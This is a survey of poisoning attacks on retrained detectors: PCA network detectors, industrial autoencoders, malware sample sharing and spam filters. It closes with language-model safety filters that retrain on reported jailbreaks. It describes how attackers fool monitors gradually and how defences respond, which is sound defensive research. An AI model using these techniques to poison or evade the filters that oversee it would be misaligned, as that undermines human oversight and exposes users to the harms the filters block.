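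Learning from whatever the system already accepts is also dangerous for complex detectors, as the face recognition results show. A possible countermeasure applies to them too. An attacker has to push towards his target, so his updates tend to point the same way, while honest changes are less consistent. Lovisotto and colleagues built a test on this difference and detected over 99% of attacks after two accepted samples. But honest changes sometimes have a consistent direction as well. When the researchers set the test to miss attacks and flag honest changes at the same rate, that rate was about 7% to 14%, depending on what had changed in the user's appearance.

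## Gradual poisoning of network and industrial detectors

An attacker misleads the centroid detector by moving its average towards a target. Other detectors learn how several measurements vary together, and an attacker can mislead them by changing that pattern. Operators retrain such detectors regularly, so the attacker can spread the change over several rounds of training. Researchers call this a boiling frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in a pot if the water heats slowly enough. They have tested it on detectors for computer networks, and have tested a related kind of gradual poisoning on detectors for industrial plants.

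### What the network detector learns

A denial-of-service attack floods a victim with traffic. On a backbone network, which carries traffic between distant sites, each link combines the traffic of many pairs of sites, so a harmful flood may barely change a link's total. In 2004, Lakhina and colleagues proposed a detector that looks for floods across all the links together, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most.

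Suppose a network has two links whose traffic rises and falls together over the day. If we plot one link's traffic against the other's, the readings lie close to a diagonal line, the first principal component. In a busy hour both links might carry 20 units more than average, but the reading stays on the line, so the detector treats it as normal. If a flood adds 30 units to the first link alone, the reading lands 21 units from the line, and a detector with a threshold of 15 raises an alarm.

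Now suppose an attacker adds traffic to the first link in widely varying amounts, unrelated to traffic on the second link. PCA finds the direction with the most variance, so the line tilts towards the first link. If the daily swings have a variance of 100 on each link and the added traffic has a variance of 150, then along the tilted line, traffic on the second link changes by only half as much as traffic on the first.

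| Reading | Distance from the line before poisoning | Distance after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Busy hour: both links 20 units above average | 0 | 8.9 |
| Flood: first link 30 units above average | 21.2 | 13.4 |

The retrained detector misses the flood because its training data include many times when traffic on the first link changed alone. Ordinary busy hours now lie further from the line, so false alarms become more likely. These figures leave out the change in the first link's average and assume the threshold stays at 15. A real detector computes its threshold from the same poisoned data, so the extra variation can also raise the threshold. Steady extra traffic would not tilt the line, because PCA subtracts each link's average before computing the line's direction.

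### Poisoning the detector on Abilene

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested this on traffic records from Abilene, the backbone of the US research network Internet2. The records covered 54 links, including those on which traffic entered and left each of Abilene's 12 sites. A reading every five minutes gave 2,016 readings a week. The detector used four components, which captured most of the variation. It split each new reading into a part that these components explained and a remainder, and raised an alarm if the remainder was too large.

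The simulated attacker planned a flood along one route between two sites. During the week before, he added decoy traffic, or "chaff", to the same route. The detector then retrained on that week's readings.

| Decoy traffic along the route | Share of floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Averaging 4% of normal traffic, for one week | 8% |
| Averaging 10% of normal traffic, for one week | 24% |
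| Growing by 5% a week, over three weeks | 50% |

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a fuller study, sets out what the attacker can know and do. He knows that the network uses a PCA detector, and he controls either a router at the site where his traffic enters or some of that site's customers. He can add traffic but cannot delay or remove anyone else's. He does not falsify the router's traffic reports, because they would then disagree with reports from neighbouring sites and could expose the router.

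The study compares attackers with three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker adds traffic at random times. A locally informed attacker can see how busy his entry link is and adds more traffic when it is already busy. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add traffic anywhere. The researchers consider this last attacker unrealistic and include him to find the limits of the method.

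In the 2008 tests, the attacker who used local knowledge to add more traffic at busy times raised the miss rate further than the one who added the same average volume at random. Adding traffic during a link's peaks makes those peaks higher, which increases variance more than spreading the same amount evenly over busy and quiet hours.

### Why gradual poisoning works

Like the centroid detector, this one never learns from readings it has flagged, so a large burst of decoy traffic may not enter the training data. A small amount is more likely to pass, and once it has tilted the components, a slightly larger amount can pass the following week. An operator who compares each week only with the one before would see only small changes.

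*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that this approach needs much less added traffic than a one-week attack and takes only moderately longer. The attacker can also choose how quickly to increase the traffic. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compares decoy traffic that grew by 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% a week. At 5% and 15%, the miss rate rose significantly within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

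Rubinstein and colleagues found in 2008 that using more components did not solve the problem, because an extra component can capture the attacker's variation, so that the detector treats it as normal traffic. The number of components was already difficult to set without an attacker. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found the method hard to tune on traffic from the Abilene and Geant backbones, and showed that an ordinary routing failure can also distort what the detector learns.

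### ANTIDOTE

ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues proposed in 2009, changes both the components and the threshold. PCA depends on variance, which squares every distance from the average, so a few extreme readings can dominate it. ANTIDOTE instead looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median.

For the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If the last value changes from 2 to 20, the variance rises to 68, while the median absolute deviation stays at 1. A burst of decoy traffic therefore has much less influence on the directions that ANTIDOTE chooses. ANTIDOTE finds these directions with an existing algorithm, PCA-GRID.

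The new components required a new threshold. The original one relies on the detector's errors following a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. The researchers saw large errors more often than that, so they used a Laplace distribution, in which such errors are more common. According to Nelson, the two thresholds were almost the same for ordinary PCA. But with the new components, the original threshold would have flagged too much normal traffic.

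Rubinstein and colleagues compared how many floods each detector caught at every possible false-alarm rate. With clean training data, ANTIDOTE and ordinary PCA performed about equally well, and the researchers describe the extra errors ANTIDOTE made as insignificant. When decoy traffic averaged 10%, PCA's performance fell significantly and ANTIDOTE's only slightly. With moderate amounts of decoy traffic, PCA began to approach random guessing.

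ANTIDOTE also rejected more of the decoy traffic before retraining, which matters most against a gradual attack. It protected nearly all of the network's 144 routes. Nelson found that ordinary PCA was especially weak on the routes between Chicago and Los Angeles. PCA's components were already nearly aligned with traffic on those routes, so a flood there left only a small remainder. The robust components had no comparable weak spot.

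A median resists extreme values only while they are in the minority, so ANTIDOTE may not withstand poisoning that affects most of a week's readings. The attacks in these tests targeted the variance that ordinary PCA relies on, so an attacker who designed decoys for ANTIDOTE might do better. The results support using robust components in place of ordinary ones, since doing so has little downside, but they come from one research network and simulated floods.

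### Detectors in industrial plants

In a waterworks or chemical plant, sensors report levels, flows and pressures to a controller, which adjusts pumps and valves. An attacker who makes a full tank appear nearly empty can cause the controller to overfill it. A detector can catch this because physical quantities are related. For example, a tank's level should rise when water is flowing into it.

Many of these detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. It learns to reconstruct ordinary readings accurately, so a large error suggests a fault or an attack. Industrial plants change over time, and in one water-treatment testbed the changes made an old detector useless. Operators therefore retrain the detector on recent readings, so an attacker who controls a sensor can influence what it learns.

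In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested such an attacker against recordings from that testbed, a scaled-down treatment plant in Singapore. The recordings covered seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. The researchers chose ten attacks that falsified sensor readings and looked for decoy readings that would make the retrained detector accept each attack. Their attacker knew everything about the detector, including when it retrained. But the attacker's false readings went to both the controller and the detector, and only readings that raised no alarm entered the training data.

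The attacker could not prepare any of the ten attacks at full size, but he could prepare four once the researchers scaled the attacks down. The table gives their sizes on a scale where the sensor's normal readings run from 0 to 1.

| False reading | Intended effect | Original size | Largest size that escaped detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level falls by 1 mm every second | Tank overflows | 0.89 | 0.55 |
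| Water level below the low mark | Tank overflows | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Water level above the high mark | Tank empties, damaging a pump | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Water level dangerously low | Tank overflows | 1.21 | 0.41 |

The second attack needed no decoys at that size, because its error was already below the detector's threshold of 0.2. It was therefore evasion, and only the other three attacks depended on poisoning. Simple changes to the detector stopped all four. Including two more related sensors stopped the three that used poisoning, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped the second attack.

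### Why larger attacks raise alarms first

Here too the attacker has to move the detector in small steps, and a larger attack takes more steps. In tests on artificial signals, the number of decoys needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the attack. Hiding an attack of size 0.4 took more decoys than there were readings in the original training data.

Training an autoencoder to reproduce the decoys' false readings can also make it worse at reproducing true ones, because it uses the same internal settings to reconstruct everything. It may then raise false alarms during normal operation and alert the operators before the attack begins. On the artificial signals, Kravchik and Shabtai could not exceed size 0.4 without triggering an alarm on either the decoys or clean data.

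The detector examines overlapping stretches of time, which further restricts the attacker because one false reading affects several judgements. Readings from each additional sensor must also stay consistent with the false one, which explains why including two more sensors was so effective. The hardest attacks to prepare raised a reading above its normal maximum, where the detector had no similar examples to learn from. Most of the ten attacks on the treatment plant involved values far outside the normal range.

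### From resistance to vulnerability

Kravchik and Shabtai concluded in 2020 that detectors based on physical processes "cannot easily be manipulated", but the group's later results were less reassuring. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) studied seven attacks on water-level sensors in the same plant and found decoys for each in at least one setting of the detector. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) repeated these results and also reported success on data from two water-distribution systems.

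The studies used different attacks. In 2020 the researchers used recordings of real attacks, which contained the false readings but not the true ones they replaced, so the researchers had to work out starting points for the decoys without them. For the later tests they imposed similar false readings on recordings of normal operation, because they had concluded that estimating the missing values would distort the results. They also left out the attacks on flow and pressure sensors, which included the largest of the original ten attacks. The 2020 study therefore probably overestimated how well the detector resists poisoning, but the later success rate also reflects easier attacks.

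Time also limited the attacker. The 2021 paper reports that an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any attack within the range of values it can output. In practice, changes in the plant would undo the decoys' effect, and a human operator would be more likely to notice a long campaign. The researchers stopped each search after 300 steps. Attacks that changed a reading gradually were the easiest to prepare and needed only one or two decoy sequences at the default threshold.

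### A plant that reacts

Recorded data cannot show how a plant would respond to the decoys, so in 2022 Kravchik and colleagues used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with twenty automatic controllers. The attacker falsified one flow sensor to force a shutdown, preferably elsewhere in the plant and after the false readings had ended.

The controllers made poisoning harder because they adjusted valves in response to each decoy, which changed readings from other sensors and could trigger an alarm or shut the plant down too early. The same false reading could cause a shutdown at one moment and not at another. The researchers had to train two more models to predict these reactions.

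With their help, all four planned attacks succeeded. Before poisoning, each attack set off dozens or hundreds of alarms. Afterwards, three set off none, and the fourth set off alarms only just before the shutdown, too late to be useful. Dynamic control therefore makes poisoning harder but does not prevent it.

The size of the attacks helps explain the contrast with 2020. In the chemical plant, the researchers searched for the smallest false readings that would still cause a shutdown, while the attacks in the treatment-plant recordings were fixed in advance. A detector that rejects large false readings gives little protection if a small one can do damage.

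The simulated attacker also had complete knowledge of the detector. In separate tests on artificial signals, the researchers prepared decoys against an autoencoder and used them on a different kind of neural network. All 70 combinations of settings failed. But the decoys reduced the second network's error by about as much as the first's, so a defender should not rely on secrecy alone. Changing only the method used to train the autoencoder gave less protection. The paper lists 16 settings in which the decoys worked against the original method, and they also worked in 13 of these with one alternative and in 9 with another. (Its text gives lower success rates because it counts 32 settings.)

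Three counter-measures made poisoning harder in the 2021 and 2022 tests:

- **A lower alarm threshold.** The researchers found that they could reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05 on the treatment-plant data without causing false alarms.
- **Longer stretches of readings.** These usually forced the attacker to use more decoys. The detector's average F1 score fell from 0.846 when it looked at single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 when it looked at 10 to 40 together.
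- **Two detectors that examine stretches of different lengths.** Either one can raise an alarm. On artificial signals, an attack of size 0.5 took 8 decoy sequences against one detector and 5 against the other, but 62 against both.

The third result is promising because the attacker has to get the same decoys past two detectors. But the researchers tested it only with artificial signals and one method of generating decoys, so it needs a trial on a working plant.

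### Blind spots under slow drift

Gradual poisoning relies on changes that a detector accepts as ordinary variation. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) added errors to the sensor readings of four simulated walking robots to measure how slow a change must be to be accepted in this way. The detectors' definition of normal behaviour stayed fixed throughout each run, so the study does not cover attackers who exploit retraining.

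Each robot had a model that predicted its next readings, and the detectors checked for unusual prediction errors. A run lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the velocity readings drifted from step 300. Hong tested each combination of 16 drift rates and three detector types in 80 runs.

When the error grew steadily, the detectors almost never detected it below a certain rate of drift and nearly always did above that rate. This threshold was lower for more sensitive detectors, but they could also raise more false alarms. Making the prediction model larger improved its accuracy without changing the threshold, because the detectors measured each error relative to the model's usual errors.

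No detector caught an error that rose and fell in a regular cycle, even at the highest setting. Hong attributes this to positive and negative errors cancelling out over each cycle. But cyclical drift is also much smaller than steady drift at the same setting. At 0.01, steady drift adds up to 7 units by the end of a run, while cyclical drift never exceeds 0.01. The highest cyclical setting, 0.5, is a fairer test, since some detectors caught steady drifts that never exceeded about 0.2 units. The detectors therefore do seem worse at catching cyclical drift, although comparing the two at equal settings exaggerates the difference.

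At one rate of drift, a one-legged hopping robot fell after an average of 25 steps, before the detectors had the roughly 50 steps of data they needed to respond. Hong recommends outside monitoring for such machines. However, the hopper fell in about half the runs even with almost no drift. For another robot, the detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift, which makes its results harder to interpret.

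## Malware detectors that learn from shared samples

Most of the attackers in the earlier sections were simulated, but antivirus firms have reported real attempts to mislead them. These firms learn partly from files that strangers upload and partly from each other's verdicts, so a mistake at one firm can spread to the rest.

### How a verdict spreads

Too many new files appear each day for analysts to examine them all by hand. In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) outlined how their employer, Microsoft, automated the work. Its system collected files from customers and other firms, analysed them, checked how other antivirus products labelled them, and wrote signatures for those it classified as malicious.

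Security firms also swap samples directly and license each other's detection software. Many use VirusTotal, a Google-owned website that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products and shares the files and verdicts with security firms.

When ten antivirus products call a file a Trojan downloader, their verdicts show an analyst where to start. But *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky Lab's own research site, Securelist, describes how product tests also give firms a reason to copy each other's mistakes. Magazines rank antivirus products by running them on hundreds of thousands of files, far more than the testers can check. The testers judge the unchecked files by where they came from and how many products flag them. A product that correctly ignores a harmless file then loses marks if its competitors flag it.

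In 2009, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to flag it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 products flagged it. Kaspersky Lab repeated the test with 20 harmless files and deliberately flagged ten of them. Within ten days, other firms, as many as 14 of them, were flagging all ten.

The figure of 14 is a maximum. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), from the rival firm ESET, pointed out that several of these firms had flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky Lab also accepted that some products had probably flagged files independently. It gave no results for the ten files it had not flagged itself, and those results would have shown how often this happened.

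False verdicts can also arise when nobody plants them. Boris Sharov, head of the Russian antivirus firm Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that, as a test, his company sent a laboratory two slightly modified harmless files and told the laboratory that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and half of all the products did a week later, although Dr.Web had never flagged them.

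### The false alarms at Microsoft

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began treating three harmless programs as malware, including an installer for a Brother printer. Jia and Batchelder (2013) report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. They traced it to hundreds of files that Microsoft had received the day before. Someone had made these files by taking harmless programs and adding fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other firms used to recognise malware.

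Microsoft's system classified the altered files as disguised malware and wrote a signature for them. Part of that signature described the harmless code, so the signature also matched the original programs. Irrelevant content in Polygraph's worm signatures let later worms escape, but here it caused the software to block legitimate programs.

Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 altered files between 6 March and 12 April. About 2,000 junk files followed from the end of April and nearly caused another false alarm. Nobody had seen any of these files in ordinary use, yet many firms flagged them and passed them on. Two of the files appeared in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that ranks antivirus products, where a firm could have lost marks for correctly ignoring them.

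The sender's purpose is less certain. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the first batch was meant to find weaknesses in Microsoft's automation and the second in its signatures. They feared that the sender would next try to make a chosen firm's product block a chosen victim's software. They searched three months of records for signs of this and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. They did not name a culprit. An accident is hard to believe, though, because the files contained pieces of several firms' signatures and arrived through a network that hides the sender's identity.

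Microsoft responded by automatically detecting harmless files that had been altered and giving them only narrow signatures, which were less likely to match other files. It also began checking customers' automatic reports for anomalies. The two researchers wanted firms across the industry to vouch for where their shared samples came from, so that a file would not gain credibility just because many firms had passed it on.

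### The allegations against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters' *Ex-Employees Say Antivirus Giant Faked Malware to Damage Rivals* reported accusations of such attacks against Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based company. Two anonymous former employees said the company had secretly caused false alarms in rivals' products for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013. They said staff altered common programs to look infected and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. According to them, co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish firms he believed were copying his software. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast as targets but would not describe any specific attack in detail.

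Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said that its 2010 experiment had been a single test, which it had made public, and that it had itself been a victim of such attacks.

The four firms had told Reuters about the following incidents, mostly before the accusation appeared.

| Firm | What it reported | Whom it suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Thousands of altered files, found in the months after the printer incident | Nobody; Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit |
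| AVG | Waves of bad samples, usually four a year for about four years, ending in early 2013 | Nobody it named |
| Avast | Many altered network drivers, in versions for different languages | Well-equipped malware writers having fun |
| Kaspersky Lab | False alarms on files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam in November 2012 | An unknown third party |

None of the three alleged targets would say whether Kaspersky Lab was responsible, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. AVG's dates fit the period the former employees described, but this only weakly supports their account. Leading antivirus firms, including Kaspersky Lab, had met privately in October 2013 to compare what had happened to them, so people in the industry could have known the dates without knowing who was behind the attacks.

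Two weeks later Reuters reported on emails from 2009 that it attributed to Eugene Kaspersky. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows* reports that the sender wanted to hit AVG with "falses" and said Kaspersky Lab had already used the method against a competitor in China in 2002 and 2003. A Chinese expert who had worked with both companies told Reuters that Kaspersky Lab had faked some of its own detections so that the competitor, Jiangmin, would copy them and cause trouble for its own customers.

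The emails do not show that anyone attacked AVG, and Kaspersky Lab said they "may not be legitimate". Sharov, whose company competes with Kaspersky Lab, also doubted the story and questioned its timing, as relations between Russia and the United States were worsening.

Several firms, including Kaspersky Lab, independently reported files made to cause false alarms, so there is good evidence that the attacks happened. The accusation against Kaspersky Lab relies on anonymous witnesses and disputed emails, and remains unproven.

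### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2020 case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". The security firm McAfee had noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It found that someone had uploaded many samples of the family within a short time. Their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time, the recorded time when a program was built.

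McAfee's researchers inferred that someone had used an automatic tool to make mutant versions of one file. Most of the mutants would not run, but several antivirus firms still classified them as the ransomware. The sender is unknown.

MITRE also claims in its entry that the mutants poisoned the data detectors use to learn to recognise this family. That is plausible, since firms learn from VirusTotal's files, but MITRE gives no measurement of any detector before and after the uploads and cites no published report. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, also lists the case, but its entry derives from MITRE's and adds no independent evidence. The uploads might have been decoys, or probes from someone testing which products still recognised the mutation tool's output.

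### False reports at Gmail

Attackers have also tried to mislead defenders with false labels instead of files. Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

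Google could see the surge of false reports, but Bursztein had to infer its purpose. He blamed "some of the most advanced spammer groups", without naming any. The inference is reasonable, since few people would report spam as wanted mail on that scale by accident, and researchers had already caught hijacked accounts doing the same at another mail provider. He did not say how many reports there were or whether they changed what the filter let through, so his account is evidence of attempts but not of success. Nelson and colleagues did measure the damage from attacks on SpamBayes, but they ran those attacks themselves in a laboratory.

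Bursztein recommends three protections against such attempts:

- **Limit each source's influence.** No small group of users or internet addresses should supply a large share of the training data.
- **Compare the new filter with the old one.** Running both on the same traffic before release shows how much retraining has changed.
- **Keep a trusted test set.** The new filter must correctly classify a fixed collection of known attacks and ordinary messages before it goes into use.

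The third protection resembles the RONI defence for spam filters, but it applies to a whole round of retraining at once. It probably shares RONI's weakness against narrowly targeted attacks.

### Choosing which files to learn from

A malware firm can avoid depending on outside verdicts by having its own experts label new files. Saul and colleagues describe this as the main answer to concept drift, and say it is effective but expensive and slow. The experts can examine only a few files, so many systems use a second model, called a drift detector, to choose them. It selects files unlike those the malware classifier was trained on, since the classifier is most likely to be wrong about them. The experts label the selected files, which then join the training data for both models.

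An attacker therefore needs the classifier to label his malware harmless and the drift detector not to flag it for an expert to examine. If he also wants to poison the system, his decoys must look unfamiliar so that the detector selects them for training, but the malware he sends later must look familiar.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested how much harder this makes an attack, using two collections of files.

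| | Windows programs (Bodmas) | Android apps (Androzoo) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training data | 4,741 malicious and 17,565 harmless, up to September 2019 | 4,542 malicious and 40,947 harmless, from 2019 |
| Later files to choose from | 2,494 malicious and 3,718 harmless, from November 2019 | 406 malicious and 3,697 harmless, from February 2020 |
| Features the attacker could change | 17 of 2,381 | Any of 16,978, within a limit |

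In most tests, experts examined the 500 most unfamiliar of the later files, or 8% of the Windows programs and 12% of the Android apps. Examining similar percentages would be a heavy workload for a firm that receives millions of files.

The simulated attacker knew 10% of the malicious files and 10% of the harmless files in the initial training data. He used them to train substitute models, then looked for one set of changes that made malware in general look harmless to those models. He could only add features, because removing features might break a program. The researchers then tried the same changes on the defender's models and averaged every result over 30 runs.

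They tested evasion and poisoning separately. For evasion, the attacker made the changes to malware and sent it to the existing models. For poisoning, he first made the same changes to harmless files and got these decoys into the training data. The experts correctly labelled every decoy as harmless, so the retrained classifier could learn to treat the changes as a sign that a file is harmless. Malware with the same changes may then get through, which is why this is called a backdoor.

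### Success against the classifier alone

Against the malware classifier without a drift detector, both methods usually worked. The ranges below cover three different substitute models.

| Files | Changes allowed | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Smallest limit tested | 78–79% | 74–86% |
| Windows | Largest limit tested | 96–100% | 91–100% |
| Android | 50 features | 71–72% | 87–88% |
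| Android | 500 features | 95–99% | Over 99% |

The poisoning figures are for 1,000 Windows decoys and 4,000 Android decoys, but using far fewer worked nearly as well. With the largest changes, 100 Windows decoys produced success rates between 87% and 100%.

The poisoning column shows the combined effect of the decoys and the changes to the programs, and those changes alone could often fool a classifier that had never seen a decoy. For small changes to Android apps, the decoys raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points. They added little on Windows programs, and with one substitute model the attacker did slightly worse after poisoning.

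### Why the drift detector was harder to fool

When the attacker also had to avoid expert review, making larger changes or sending more decoys sometimes lowered his overall success because of how the detectors measure unfamiliarity.

One of them, CADE, trains an autoencoder to place harmless files close together and malicious files close together, with a wide gap between the two groups. It treats a new file as unfamiliar if the file is much farther from the centre of each group than that group's files usually are.

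In a simplified example, files lie along a line, with the harmless group centred on 0, the malicious group on 10, and the classifier's boundary at 5. If the attacker's changes move a malicious file from 10 to 1, the classifier labels it harmless and CADE does not flag it. If larger changes move it to −8, the classifier labels it harmless with even more confidence, because it is further from the boundary, but CADE sends it to an expert because it is far from both groups. The largest changes produced combinations of features that no ordinary program had, which by CADE's measure often moved the malware past the harmless group instead of into it.

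The other detector, Transcendent, scores a file mainly by comparing its distance from a boundary between the two classes with the distances of the training files. In the same picture, a file at −8 looks like a very typical harmless file. Large changes designed to fool the classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than against CADE.

Transcendent can measure this distance using an autoencoder or the classifier's own internal description of each file. On the Windows programs, the attacker succeeded much more often against the version that uses the classifier's description, because that description does not force the two classes far apart and malware has less distance to cover. A defender who wants the second model to catch the classifier's mistakes therefore has some reason to build it differently from the classifier.

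Extra decoys could backfire because an autoencoder must give different decoys different positions to reconstruct them, and there is limited room near the centre of the harmless group. As the number of decoys grew, the autoencoder learned to place files with the attacker's changes, including his malware, further from that centre. In one Windows test with a small autoencoder, increasing the decoys from 100 to 1,000 raised the altered malware's average distance from the harmless centre from 1.15 to 2.33.

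A larger autoencoder, which should have more room, showed no such increase on the Windows programs, but the distance did grow on the more varied Android data. Both results fit the crowding explanation. But when the attacker prepared the changes with a substitute classifier instead of a substitute autoencoder, the distance for the small autoencoder fell slightly, so crowding does not explain every result.

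The poisoning tests also gave the attacker an unusual advantage. To isolate the effect of the decoys, Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had supplied every file added to the training data between the first training and the retraining. In a working system, most of the newly selected files would probably come from other people. Those files, both malware and harmless programs, would take some of the experts' attention away from the decoys and give the retrained models examples that weren't designed to mislead them.

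## Language-model filters that retrain on reported attacks

Companies that run language models train them to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get past this training, called jailbreaks. Many companies therefore add a separate filter, usually a smaller model, that reads each request and often each answer, and blocks the harmful ones. Retraining the main model after every new jailbreak would be slow and expensive, whereas a company can retrain a small filter in hours.

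Operators can choose how much a filter covers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its new filters initially covered only biological weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic calls false positives inevitable but expects them to affect only a narrow range of requests.

### From one attack to a new filter

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest defences within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, therefore gave up on building a filter that nobody could beat. They tried instead to block a whole class of attacks after seeing one or a few examples. Their best method has four steps:

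1. The operator finds a successful attack. The method assumes that a slower check can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it.
2. A language model writes variants of the attack, about 1,000 for each type.
3. The operator retrains the filter on the attack, its variants and a supply of harmless requests.
4. The operator adjusts the filter's threshold so that it refuses about as many requests as before.

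The evaluation covered six types of attack and three language models. Retraining the filter on one example of each type cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions the filter had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Across both tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter learned only from the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it also learned from the full set of variants.

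Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. But the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the good result. They also warn that rapid response gives little protection if a single answer can cause serious harm. It suits misuse that takes many exchanges, which gives the operator time to react.

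### Use in deployed systems

Anthropic adopted the method for the filters it introduced in 2025. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people the company had asked to attack an earlier filter. Anthropic divided the prompts by date and trained a filter on variants of the older half. The success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Dividing by date makes the test realistic, since a deployed filter also has to use past attacks to stop later ones.

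Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though putting it into service could take days. The update also raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more harmless biology examples in the training data would probably fix this.

OpenAI describes a similar "rapid response loop" for Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can act for the user. In December 2025 the company retrained the agent's model and strengthened the safeguards around it after its own automated tests found a new class of attack. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI doubts anyone will ever fully solve the underlying problem, so it expects to keep updating the agent's defenses.

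### Six rounds at Sangfor

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a commercially used filter that largely updates itself. The filter belongs to Sangfor, a Chinese security company where some of the researchers work.

People still decide when an update begins. When a new way of disguising harmful requests appears, Sangfor's security staff describe it and collect at least 30 examples from customers, internal exercises, published research and online forums. When the filter misses a kind of harmful content it was not trained on, a customer usually reports it, such as a bank that notices requests for help with gambling. A program also looks for conversations unlike anything in the training data and groups similar ones. Once a group has 30 conversations, staff decide whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask about,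 or noise.

An earlier system depended more on unusual requests to trigger its updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that the system's filter adapted to new attacks after a median of two update steps. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on two kinds of misinformation, the requests looked so ordinary that it never started an update.

After Sangfor's staff confirm a problem, language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. Some of the harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones, so the filter cannot succeed just by blocking a subject or a style. The system checks each example's format and label, and the balance of the whole batch. It then keeps every example that the current filter classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and some easy ones. Each new version starts from the same base model and trains on everything kept so far, so a bad version does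 not affect later ones.

The system releases a new version only if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 0.95 and its score on every earlier threat has dropped by no more than 0.05. If the score on the new threat is below 0.90, the system writes new examples and tries again. A version that falls between these limits gets an extra stage of training. After two failures, a person takes over.

The table shows F1 scores for six of the threats.

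| Round | New threat | Original filter | After this round | After round six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disguised requests, style A | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 2 | Misinformation about territory | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 5 | Disguised requests, style B | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6 | Disguised requests, style C | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

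The updates reduced both kinds of error. The original filter wrongly blocked 67% of harmless requests written in style B, while the version released after round five blocked under 2%. The share of harmful gambling requests that the filter caught rose from 43% to 99%. Scores on six public tests of general filtering barely changed, so the updates did not weaken the filter's earlier abilities.

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language that the example-writing models were weak in. Most of the test requests came from Sangfor's own traffic, but the final filter also scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on attacks that the researchers rebuilt from three published papers. The filter had not trained on those attacks, so it had probably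 learned more than patterns specific to Sangfor's data.

### Why each report carries so much weight

In the main SpamBayes experiment, the filter trained on the attacker's 101 messages alongside 10,000 others. A filter that learns about a new threat from 30 examples has far fewer others to offset each one, and Peng and colleagues' method can learn from a single attack. Generating variants of a report doesn't fix this, because they add no independent evidence that the report was right and can all repeat its mistakes.

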